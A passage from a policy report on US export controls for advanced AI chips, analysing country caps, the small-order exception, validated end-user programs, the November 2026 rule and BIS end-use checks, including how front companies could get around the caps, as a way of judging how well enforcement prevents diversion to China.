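Small orders were also exempt. Under a license exception, a buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without the seller applying for a license. Sellers had to notify BIS before single shipments of 3.2 million TPP. The table converts these limits into chips, using ChinaTalk's figure that a B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100.

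| Limit in the diffusion rule | TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Country cap with full increase for assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 680 |
| Advance notice of a single shipment | 3.2 million | 200 | 80 |

As the last column shows, a cap in TPP does not loosen when chips get faster. The country simply gets fewer of them.

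### A bound on losses

A country cap affects diversion only by limiting how many chips smugglers could take from that country's licensed trade. As a hypothetical example, suppose buyers in a country want 300,000 H100s over three years and smugglers divert 20 percent of the chips imported. Without a cap, smugglers would divert 60,000 chips, and a cap that halved imports would halve that number.

| | H100s entering the country | Diverted at 20 percent | Diverted if all of them leak |
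|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 300,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| Cap | 50,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Doubled cap | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

Only the figures in the last column are guaranteed. The middle column assumes that the share of diverted chips stays the same under a cap, which is probably too optimistic. Smugglers earn large profits, which let them apply early and pay more than an honest data center. BIS would have presumed approval for every applicant until the cap was full, so the early applicants would have got the chips. If smugglers in the example wanted 40,000 chips and got in first, the cap would reduce diversion by a third, from 60,000 chips to 40,000, and cut honest buyers' supply from 240,000 to 10,000.

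The bound also applies to each country separately. With about 150 countries in the middle group, the caps added up to about 7.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 466,000, which would fit under the caps of ten countries. A smuggler who found Malaysia's cap exhausted could have set up a company in another country. BIS might well have become suspicious if a country with hardly any data centers had suddenly ordered 50,000 chips, but then the license review, not the cap, would have stopped the smuggler. A front company that passed as Japanese or German would have faced no cap.

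A country cap does not detect diversion. BIS planned to calculate each country's running total by adding up the licenses it had issued, and to publish the total on a dashboard. That total would not have changed if chips had been moved from Malaysia to China.

### How front companies could get around it

The small-order exception was the weakest point of the country cap. BIS counted only licensed chips toward the cap, and small orders needed no license, so a country could import them in addition to its cap. A Census Bureau notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, justifies the exception on the grounds that it let limited quantities of chips flow around the world, far fewer than a developer needs to train the most advanced models. That reasoning makes sense if the concern is one large cluster in the wrong hands, but smugglers can collect many small lots and combine them in China.

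BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* and the rest of the rule's text contained some safeguards. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by founding subsidiaries. The exception did not cover sales through distributors or later transfers within the country. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days after the export.

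These safeguards depend on knowing who the ultimate parent is. Ten front companies with ten different nominee owners would count as ten unrelated buyers. If each of them received its full allowance every year, they would get

10 companies × 1,700 H100s × 3 years = 51,000 H100s,

slightly more than the whole country's cap. In the example above, where smugglers also divert 20 percent of the licensed chips, the total would be 61,000. That is about what the country would have lost with no cap. With thirty front companies it would be 163,000.

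Thirty shell companies might cost around $100,000, at a few thousand dollars each, while one company's yearly allowance of H100s would be worth over $40 million at $25,000 per chip. In Grunewald and Fist's model, a typical Chinese vendor sells about 1,560 chips a year, which one front company could have supplied without a license.

The ban on distributors would have made this harder. Known smugglers mostly buy from resellers, but under the exception they would have had to deal directly with an exporter such as a server maker, which might ask why a new company with no staff needs 1,700 high-end processors. BIS would also have had the certificates, and if its staff had reviewed them, they could easily have spotted a group of young companies all buying just under the limit. But the certificate was the buyer's own statement, and the seller faced little risk if it did not check it.

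BIS could have lowered the limit. At 200 H100s a year per company, ten front companies would have gotten only 6,000 chips in three years. But many universities and small firms with legitimate orders above that level would then have needed licenses, and BIS would have had to process their applications.

### The case for caps

Preventing diversion was only one of the reasons for the rule. BIS argued in the preamble that advanced AI models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance, but could also bring large economic and social benefits if trustworthy companies ran them under secure conditions. BIS therefore wanted to influence where the largest chip clusters were built. The three-year totals were meant to give industry some predictability. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies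 (CSIS), lists preventing diversion, which increasingly ran through third countries, among the aims the rule tried to balance.

A cap limits how many chips can be diverted even if the diversion goes undetected, as long as nobody can evade the cap. Every other tool requires someone to notice a problem, such as a false address, a missing server or a late reply.

Caps could also give host governments more reason to prevent diversion. The Malaysian government loses little today if chips pass through the country on their way to China. Under a cap, every diverted chip would use up part of the allocation available to Malaysian data centers, and a government that gave assurances could get up to twice as much. The think tank commentary FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) describes the rule as tying a country's access to computing power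 to its willingness to prevent diversion. Since no cap ever took effect, there is no evidence on whether governments would have responded by policing their own companies.

### The objections

According to Morrison Foerster, industry and partner governments protested the rule in the months after its publication. FDD, which wants strict controls on China, also thought the rule was too rigid and expected it to hold back American allies and partners.

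The rule's country caps were open to several objections. The cap was the same for every country in the middle group, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could license as many chips as Malta. Ten members of the European Union were in the most favored group and the other seventeen were under caps, although the EU is a single market without internal customs checks. The cap also took no account of a country's record on diversion, so Malaysia, through which smuggled chips had passed, had the same cap of 50,000 H100s as a country through which none had.

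BIS could have fixed some of this by setting each cap according to the size of a country's economy or the data centers it was already building. But any cap low enough to hurt smugglers also turns away honest buyers, unless something else separates the two groups. If BIS had given the country in the example its full 300,000 chips, honest buyers would have lost nothing, but the cap would have had no effect on diversion. The diffusion rule's validated end-user programs were supposed to separate honest buyers from smugglers.

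Refusing exports also moves trade to the countries where permission is easiest to get, and buyers who cannot get American chips may look for other suppliers. The law firm Steptoe's analysis *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* warns that if Washington replaces a common rule with separate deals with each government, those deals could fragment the export control regime and make it easier to divert chips to China.

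### The cap in the three test cases

The front company in case A buys its sealed servers from a distributor, so it could not have used the small-order exception. The seller would have had to apply for a license and name the front company as the buyer. BIS would have seen the name before the servers left, which would have helped somewhat, but with a presumption of approval, the company's website, address and plausible papers might have been enough to get the license. The cap would have mattered only once Malaysia had used up its allowance of 50,000 H100s. After that, BIS would have refused the front company along with every other applicant, and the people behind it could have tried again through Thailand.

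In case B, the working cloud company gets its licenses, and BIS adds the chips to Malaysia's total. This total, called the "installed base" in the regulation, is a sum of licensed chips, and nobody counts the chips actually installed. It therefore does not change when some of them later go to China. The cap still limits how many chips one company can divert. The suspected shortfall at Megaspeed, tens of thousands of chips, is similar in scale to a whole country's three-year allocation. Under an enforced cap, a company could hardly have imported enough chips for that many to go missing, unless BIS had approved it as a validated end user.

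A cap helps a little in case C, where pings do not help at all. The company with a hidden Chinese owner cannot get more licensed chips than Malaysia's cap allows, even if BIS never discovers the owner. This protection is weak, since one such company could still own tens of thousands of H100s and, with enough nominees, could add small orders on top.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies were due to start complying with most of the diffusion rule on May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. FDD noted that the administration had not put forward a clear alternative.

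The rule nevertheless stayed in the regulations. In June 2026 the cap of 790 million TPP was still in the *Regional stability* section of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. This caused some confusion because, in the diffusion rule, BIS had moved an older control into the new worldwide license requirement. The older control was the license requirement of November 2023, which the hidden owner in case C is trying to get around. When BIS suspended the worldwide requirement, exporters could not be sure that the older control had survived. BIS did not confirm that it had until May 31, 2026, more than a year later. BIS also said in the same guidance that genuine data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

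During the suspension, sellers needed no license to sell to a Malaysian company without a Chinese parent. The front company in case A could order H100s without BIS seeing its name, as long as the seller did not know where the servers were really going. The caps might have done little to stop such a company, but the suspension also removed the license application, which would have created a record.

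A March 2026 draft would instead have made the requirements stricter as orders grew. That would have spared small buyers and focused effort on the largest orders. But as with the small-order exception, smugglers could have evaded the stricter requirements by splitting a large order among several companies, and BIS would again have needed to know which companies belonged together. BIS did not use the draft to replace the diffusion rule. The replacement it issued in November based the new requirement on the destination and the location of the buyer's headquarters.

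### The November 2026 rule

The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Most of the attention went to its control on remote access to data centers, the only part of the rule covered in BIS's press release (2026). According to that release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which let the Commerce Department put it into force before asking for comments. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

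The rule repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the caps and the worldwide license requirement. BIS kept the provision that applies US law to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination. This matters for diversion because manufacturers outside the United States make nearly all AI chips. Without the provision, a license requirement for Malaysia would not cover a server shipped there directly from a factory in Taiwan.

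The rule replaced the caps with the earlier license requirements for three groups of countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS says it added these five countries because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, which it calls unacceptable elsewhere in the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) attributes the finding to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

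Public evidence for such a finding is readily available for Singapore and Malaysia. WorldECR (2025), a trade publication on export controls, reported that Singapore warned companies in April 2025 against using its territory to evade other countries' controls on AI technology. Singapore's authorities suspected that controlled Nvidia chips had gone from Singapore to Malaysia as part of an evasion scheme. They charged three men with fraud after an American investigation into how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek got its chips had touched on Singapore. The 2,400 H100s that sat in a rented Malaysian data center for a few weeks fit the same pattern. This evidence does not show what share of the chips sold to either country is diverted.

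Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Singapore without waiting for a license, while a Japanese or German competitor in the same building needs one. The exemption saves BIS a lot of work on large, well-known buyers. It also relies on American companies being unlikely to divert chips, which the Hsu and Super Micro cases give some reason to doubt. The reports at least give BIS a list of who received what, which it can later compare with other records. The obvious way for a smuggler in Malaysia to exploit the exemption is to acquire a parent company in Delaware and claim that its headquarters are in the United States. How hard that is depends on how closely sellers and BIS examine the claim.

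The new requirement does more than a cap in case A, because the seller has to name the front company before the servers ship, and BIS can ask who runs it, what it needs the chips for and whether it has a data center. In case B the license for the first order may be easy to get, because the company is real. But every further order also needs a license, and BIS can refuse one if the company cannot account for the earlier chips. In case C the buyer has to state in the application who owns it, but a company that has hidden its parent will presumably lie.

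A license requirement does not limit the total number of chips exported. If BIS approves a bad application for 100,000 chips, smugglers can divert all of them. Under the diffusion rule's basic cap, BIS could not have licensed more than 50,000 for Malaysia. The five-country rule therefore depends much more on the quality of BIS's review than the cap did. Good review requires staff, and five busy markets will produce many applications, even without the American buyers.

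Smugglers can also move to a sixth country. BIS has prepared for this by letting the commerce secretary add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. This is faster than writing a new rule, but the Commerce Department first has to notice that the trade has moved. Import statistics may show the move within months, but many chips could have passed through by then.

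In the rule, the Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries whose governments tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower status in the export control system or sanctions on the companies involved. Under the diffusion rule, a cooperative government could have earned up to 50,000 additional H100s for its country. The November rule offers the five governments no comparable reward, and BIS has not promised to take a country off the list if diversion there declines.

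## License conditions and validated end users

Under the November 2026 rule, BIS has to decide which buyers in Malaysia and four other countries may have advanced chips. It can license each sale, with or without conditions, or approve a buyer in advance as a validated end user.

An ordinary license lets BIS review the buyer again with every order, but honest buyers have to wait. According to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company was about to run out of computing capacity in the United Arab Emirates when its licenses came through in 2025. Advance approval avoids such delays, but BIS then receives no new application to prompt another review if the buyer's owners or plans change.

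### From factories to data centers

BIS started the validated end-user program in 2007 for civilian companies in China, mostly manufacturers, and later extended it to India. An approved company may use the goods only at its own site or one it effectively controls, and may pass them on only as BIS allows, according to *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024), a note by the law firm Nixon Peabody. BIS can also withdraw an approval, and it removed three companies from the program in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024).

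In October 2024 BIS opened the program to data centers. According to BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the change was meant to make exports of the goods a data center needs, including AI chips, quick and reliable. Applicants had to list the goods they wanted and the intended uses. Only data centers in countries for which exporters needed a license could apply. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* (2024) gives Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Vietnam as examples. A Malaysian company had no reason to apply, because sellers did not then need a license for Malaysia.

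Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how the diffusion rule of January 2025 split the data center program in two. A universal validated end user, with headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partner countries, could build data centers almost anywhere with one authorization. A national validated end user could have its headquarters in any country not under a US arms embargo, but needed an authorization for each location. If its home country was neither the United States nor a partner country, that country's government also had to have an arrangement with the United States.

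Universal validated end users could place at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the favored group, and at most 7 percent in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company that wanted 50,000 H100s in Malaysia would therefore have needed about 714,000 worldwide (50,000 ÷ 0.07). Few companies have that many, and one that did would risk far more than its Malaysian business by diverting chips.

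National validated end users had fixed allocations of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs per company over two years, according to a White House fact sheet. That was more than six times the basic cap for a whole country, so a mistaken approval could have allowed many more chips to be diverted than a country cap would have stopped.

### What the diffusion rule demanded of operators

In return for these large allocations, operators would have had to accept far more supervision than an ordinary buyer. BIS set out the duties in a supplement to its regulations. The main ones were:

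| Subject | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Be free of control or influence from China and other embargoed countries, and report stakes and loans from companies there |
| Transport | Document who holds the chips on the way, count them on arrival, and report theft or loss within 30 days |
| Buildings | Have no windows in server areas, and have either guards around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response |
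| Cybersecurity | Meet a strict US government standard for cloud services, with yearly certification by an accredited outside assessor |
| Staff | Vet everyone with unescorted access, and exclude people who have worked for China's government, military or intelligence services |
| Chip accounting | Report to BIS every February 1 and August 1 how many chips each facility holds and how many the company has lost, scrapped, moved or resold |
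| Inspection | Keep records for five years and cooperate with BIS audits of records and buildings |

A universal validated end user also had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips from one country to another.

Most of these duties protect against outsiders, such as thieves and hackers, and do little if the operator itself is the smuggler. For example, the yearly certification covers security, and an assessor can confirm that a server area has no windows without counting the servers in it.

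The duties on transport and chip accounting address diversion more directly. BIS could have compared the number of chips sellers shipped to a company with the number the company reported. To hide missing chips, the company would have had to invent losses, and an unusually high failure rate would have stood out against other operators' rates. But the company would have written the report itself, so BIS would have had to visit the data center to verify it.

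### What is left of the program

Companies never had to comply with most of these duties, because BIS never enforced the diffusion rule. The repeal in November 2026 also covered what BIS called "other regulatory changes" that the rule had made. Those changes included the universal and national categories, so they were presumably repealed too, although Morrison Foerster describes the repeal as covering only most of the rule.

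The status of the October 2024 data center program is less clear. It came from a separate rule, and its application requirements were still in the regulations in June 2026, in BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention the program. An operator that wanted to use it now would have to ask BIS whether it is still available.

It is also unclear whether BIS ever approved a data center operator under the program. BIS lists approved buyers in its regulations, but the list can lag. Nixon Peabody mentions a company that had its approval letter before BIS added it to the list. The large Gulf buyers, for whom the program seemed designed, got their chips through licenses and later through a separate list. That suggests the program has mattered little in practice.

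### The conditions on H200 sales to China

License conditions have had more practical importance, and the most detailed public example concerns sales to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. It covers the H200 and other chips below the limits on TPP and memory bandwidth described earlier. BIS reviews an application case by case if the seller certifies, with supporting evidence, that it meets conditions including these:

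- American customers have enough of the product, and exports to China will not delay their orders or take up factory capacity that they need.
- Total exports of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no prohibited user will get remote access to them.
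- The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers and has described its physical security.
- An independent American laboratory will test the chips before each shipment.

The 50 percent ceiling limits shipments of each product to China, counted from its launch, to half of those to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers since launch, it could send up to 300,000 to China. BIS's introduction to the rule expresses the ceiling in chips and the regulation itself uses total processing performance (TPP), but the result is the same for a single product. The ceiling rises with American sales, so it does not fix how much computing power China can buy. It is meant to keep China from getting ahead of the United States, and it would not stop a licensed buyer from passing chips to the military.

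The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It chooses a sample from each batch and checks that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows. This would expose a seller that included a faster model, but it does not track the chips after export.

The buyer is mainly responsible for screening customers. If it rents out computing power, it must give the seller a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The seller passes the list to BIS. The buyer must also promise not to transfer an AI model's trained parameters to undisclosed users unless BIS agrees.

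The conditions are therefore easiest to check when they concern activity in the United States. BIS can compare a seller's claims about American sales with the seller's accounts and can ask the laboratory for its results. It is much less likely to find out who logs in to a data center in Shenzhen. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but the limits on its investigations in China apply here too. Location pings would not help, since a licensed H200 is supposed to be in China.

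Legal sales could reduce diversion by giving Chinese companies less reason to buy smuggled H200s. They would not reduce demand for smuggled B200s, which are too powerful to qualify for a license. Legal sales also make smuggled H200s harder to recognize. When BIS licensed no H200s for China, any H200 there was evidence of a violation, but now an investigator needs the serial number to tell a smuggled one from a licensed one.

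The rule treats a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries more strictly than the company itself. The parent can apply for H200s in Shenzhen and get a case-by-case review, but BIS still presumes denial for its subsidiary in Malaysia. The hidden owner in case C therefore still has a reason to stay hidden, even if it wants a chip it might be allowed to buy at home.

BIS expects the rule to add about 100 applications a year and estimates that each form takes half an hour to fill in. The half hour can hardly include collecting the evidence, so the real burden on sellers is likely much larger.

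### Approved buyers in the Gulf

The terms of export licenses are usually confidential, so the public knows the conditions on the large Gulf sales mainly from announcements and leaks. Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024) reports, citing two sources, that one license prohibited using a UAE facility to train models for people from embargoed countries, including China. BIS approved that license in September 2024. Middle East Eye reports that Microsoft later received a license that included Nvidia's far more advanced GB300.

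In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge whether they would stop diversion or only document it.

For the UAE, BIS went further in July 2026 and created something close to a new validated end-user program for one country. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the license requirement for AI chips but exempts buyers on an approved list. In late August the list, BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026), covered:

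- the UAE's government agencies, including the armed forces;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by the April date or apply again. The commerce secretary decides on a new applicant within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

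The list imposes no duties on chip security, reporting or inspection, whereas the diffusion rule required a count of the chips in every facility twice a year. The UAE and the companies may have accepted such duties in unpublished agreements. BIS says it assesses each company's compliance record, but its reasons for the rule also include military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Cooperation and investment may be good reasons to favor the UAE, but they are not evidence that a particular data center will keep its chips.

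BIS expects the exemption to save about 50 license applications a year, or 25 hours of paperwork. Buyers surely benefit most from no longer having to wait for a license.

### Screening by sellers

Most buyers have no advance approval, so the seller is the first to examine them. In May 2025 BIS published guidance on how to do this, which the law firm Wiley summarizes in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. A seller should check when the customer was founded and who owns it, and ask for a certificate naming the end user and the other parties to the sale. It should also get a written statement from the data center that the customer may operate there and that the building has the necessary infrastructure. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* adds warning signs from the same guidance, including a sudden jump in orders and a residential address.

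These checks are cheap and would catch careless smugglers, but a careful one can pass them by buying a company that is several years old and renting space in a real data center, as the broker did for the 2,400 H100s in Malaysia. The data center could then truthfully confirm that its new tenant had enough power and cooling.

The November 2026 rule also requires data centers to check their own customers, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Data centers need a license to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, which means more than 12 million TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another note by Wiley. That is about 760 H100s. Existing providers above the limit have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. Since 2009, BIS had held that its rules did not cover renting computing power,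 so many providers have never had to screen customers for Chinese ownership.

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that work together as one. This makes it harder for a provider to split a large Chinese customer's computing among its own buildings. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers, and none of them would see the total.

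Sellers also have a conflict of interest, which grows with the size of the customer. Megaspeed reportedly bought more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion from 2023 on (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*, 2026). According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, when American and Singaporean officials also visited the company.

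Nvidia says it chose to stop selling to Megaspeed, but it stopped only after the government had asked for the records, and by then Megaspeed had been a major customer for about two years. Nobody has proved in court that Megaspeed diverted chips, so Nvidia's screening may not have missed a smuggler. But the case shows that a seller can deliver many chips to one customer before anyone resolves doubts about that customer.

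The government was also slow to act. It put Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in November 2026, 17 months after the visit. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four departments had wanted the listing for months while the Commerce Department held back.

BIS had to name the affiliates individually because *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) suspends until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend the blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. Until then, a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and the seller has to notice the connection.

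### Can a few large operators be trusted with most of the chips?

Advance approval is based on the idea that a few cloud companies buy most AI chips, so BIS can cover most of the volume by examining only those companies. It can spend weeks on each one, with help from intelligence agencies, but perhaps only an hour on a small buyer. Large operators also have more to lose. Amazon or Microsoft would be unlikely to risk its access to Nvidia's chips and its business with the US government for the profit on a few thousand smuggled chips.

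Suppose exporters ship a million chips a year. Ten approved operators get 80,000 each, and 500 smaller buyers share the other 200,000. A decision about one approved operator would then affect 80,000 chips, compared with an average of 400 for a smaller buyer.

| What goes wrong | Chips diverted |
|---|---|
| The small buyers divert 20 percent of their chips | 40,000 |
| One of the ten approved operators diverts half of its chips | 40,000 |
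| Both | 80,000 |

Vetting ten companies covers 80 percent of the chips, but wrongly approving just one of them doubles the loss. BIS also gets less warning of a mistake, because approved operators no longer submit an application for each order. The diffusion rule required regular reports and audits to make up for this. An approved list without such requirements, like the published one for the UAE, depends almost entirely on the original vetting.

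How much diversion validated end-user approvals address depends on who the smugglers are. In Grunewald and Fist's model for 2024, most diverted chips moved in small lots through shell companies and resellers. If that is right, approving large operators would cover most exports but little of the diversion, though it could free BIS staff to look at smaller buyers. The Megaspeed and Super Micro cases suggest otherwise, since each involves billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Both routes probably matter, but no one has good enough data to say which carries more chips now.

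The operators that are easiest to vet are also the least likely to smuggle. It is easy to check who owns an American cloud company with published accounts and thousands of shareholders. A fast-growing private company in Southeast Asia is harder to judge, and approving it would allow more legitimate trade but also carry a greater risk of smuggling. BIS would have to be willing to refuse such companies, and their governments would object.

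An approval can also be hard to withdraw once customers depend on the data center. BIS can stop new shipments, but the chips already there would remain, and stopping repairs and software updates would hurt customers, possibly including American companies. The threat of withdrawal is more convincing against an operator with several competitors than against the only large one in a country.

A validated end user program puts small, honest buyers at a disadvantage if it sets strict requirements for everyone. A university with 200 chips cannot afford round-the-clock guards, so it would have to apply for ordinary licenses and might wait longer than a cloud company buying a thousand times as many. Exempting small buyers would avoid this but create the same loophole as the small-order exception.

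### The three test cases

The front company in case A would not apply to become a validated end user, since it has no data center. It needs an ordinary license now that Malaysia is on the list of risky destinations, and BIS could make the license conditional on proof of delivery. For example, the intended data center might have to confirm the chips' serial numbers within 30 days. The first shipment could still disappear, but BIS could then refuse to license a second.

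Smugglers might instead use an approved buyer's name. The UAE exemption depends on who ultimately receives and uses the chips, so a reseller could claim its order was for a company on the list. The seller can catch this by calling the supposed buyer on a number obtained independently of the order form. Regular chip accounting by approved companies would also expose the false claim, because the named company would not report chips it had never received.

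The cloud company in case B would pass most vetting, and it may not have decided to smuggle when it applied. If it had to account for its chips twice a year, it could move some to China in February and would not have to explain their absence until August. It could then report them as defective or simply lie.

A duty to report has some value even against a company that diverts chips and lies about it. A false report to BIS is an offense in itself, so prosecutors would not have to prove where each missing chip went. The employees who prepare the report would also have to know about the diversion or be deceived, so more people could expose it. But BIS would need independent information, from a visit or from the chips themselves, to discover that the report was false.

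Vetting works best in case C, because it examines who owns the company. Under the diffusion rule, BIS would have applied the tests that the US government uses for contractors with access to classified information. These tests cover debts, senior managers and foreign influence as well as formal ownership. A nominee who holds shares for a Chinese company might appear on the register as the sole owner, so an exporter who checked only the register would miss the Chinese company's involvement. Under vetting, the nominee would have trouble explaining where $100 million for chips came from.

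The hidden parent could also buy out an honest founder after the approval. Under an ordinary license, BIS could ask about ownership again at the next order, while an approved buyer would have to report the change itself. Being on the UAE list would not make chip sales to the company lawful, because approval does not override license requirements based on the end user, according to the Federal Register. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) classes the requirement for companies with a Chinese parent as one of these. BIS could therefore act against the company as soon as it learned of the new parent, but the approval would give it no way to find out.

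## On-site end-use checks and private auditors

A company's own report on its chips is of little use unless someone occasionally visits the data center and counts them. BIS makes such end-use checks for all kinds of controlled goods. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) examines checks related to Russia and Belarus and describes the process in detail.

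### How a check works

BIS calls a visit before shipment a pre-license check and a visit after delivery a post-shipment verification. Both follow roughly the same steps:

1. A BIS analyst searches shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments or buyers.
2. The analyst notifies the foreign company, its government or both, and BIS arranges a date through the US embassy.
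3. An export control officer, usually one posted at an embassy or consulate, visits the buyer, looks for the goods and collects evidence such as photographs and shipping papers. Agents from the United States fly to countries that no officer covers.
4. The officer recommends a rating, and a supervisor in BIS makes the final decision.

A "favorable" rating means the buyer is following the rules. An "unfavorable" rating means something is wrong, for example that the goods have gone elsewhere. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or was not at its address.

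BIS officers have no police powers abroad. They can enter a Malaysian data center only if the company lets them in and the Malaysian government doesn't object, so companies cooperate mainly for fear of losing American goods. If BIS cannot confirm that a buyer is genuine, it may put the buyer on its Unverified List. According to a legal note on JD Supra, BIS can do this even if the host government prevented the check. Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* explains that sellers can then no longer use license exceptions for that buyer and need a signed statement from it for each shipment. Since October 2022, if a host government is still blocking the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts proceedings to put the company on the much stricter Entity List.

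BIS often fails to use this threat. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, 94 of the checks related to Russia and Belarus ended as unverified, but BIS added companies to the Unverified List after only eight of them. In one case, a company did not respond to BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up. Listing is optional, but BIS analysts told the Office of Inspector General that they should have nominated the companies in 19 of these cases. BIS also keeps an internal watch list, which it uses to flag companies that later apply for licenses. Analysts should add a company to it within days of a failed check, but in one case they took nearly two years.

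### How many checks BIS makes

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. The previous year, BIS officers made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to the findings of a House bill on Congress.wiki.

Officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,600. Axios (2025) reported in June that BIS had 12 such officers, so each made about 135 checks a year on average, or two to three a week. The officers also have to travel and write reports, which leaves little time for each visit.

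The officers are also thinly spread. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counts officers in nine foreign locations and says one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, a region central to chip smuggling. That officer handled every kind of controlled product, not only chips.

BIS publishes no separate figure for end-use checks on AI chips. Grunewald writes in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a proposal co-written with Onni Aarne of IAPS, that BIS likely conducts very few routine checks on them.

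A second audit, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), gives figures for exports to China and Hong Kong. It counted 174 post-shipment verifications in fiscal year 2024, about 0.01 percent of that year's 1.8 million exports. BIS had objected to a similar percentage in the earlier audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, are harmless. That objection is fair, but the second audit also found that BIS did not finish all the checks it had chosen to make. Of the 642 it approved over five years, 99 were still open months or years later, including 23 for which nobody had made the visit, and BIS's managers learned of this from the auditors.

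The Trump administration wants to expand the program considerably. Its request for fiscal year 2027 includes $450 million for BIS, nearly twice the previous year's budget, according to Mondaq. The head of BIS, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to a House committee in July, gave the figures for enforcement:

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
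| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

If 65 officials each made 135 checks a year, BIS could make nearly 8,800. But Congress may grant less than the administration asks for. For 2026, the administration requested $303 million, according to Axios, and BIS got $235 million. IAPS expects that even the full $450 million would leave BIS short of resources. Kessler told the committee that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

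CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that more BIS staff, attachés in transshipment hubs and more rigorous checks would do more against diversion than requiring new features in chips. Whether more staff would be enough depends on how many visits it takes to find missing chips.

### How many chips to check, and how many sites

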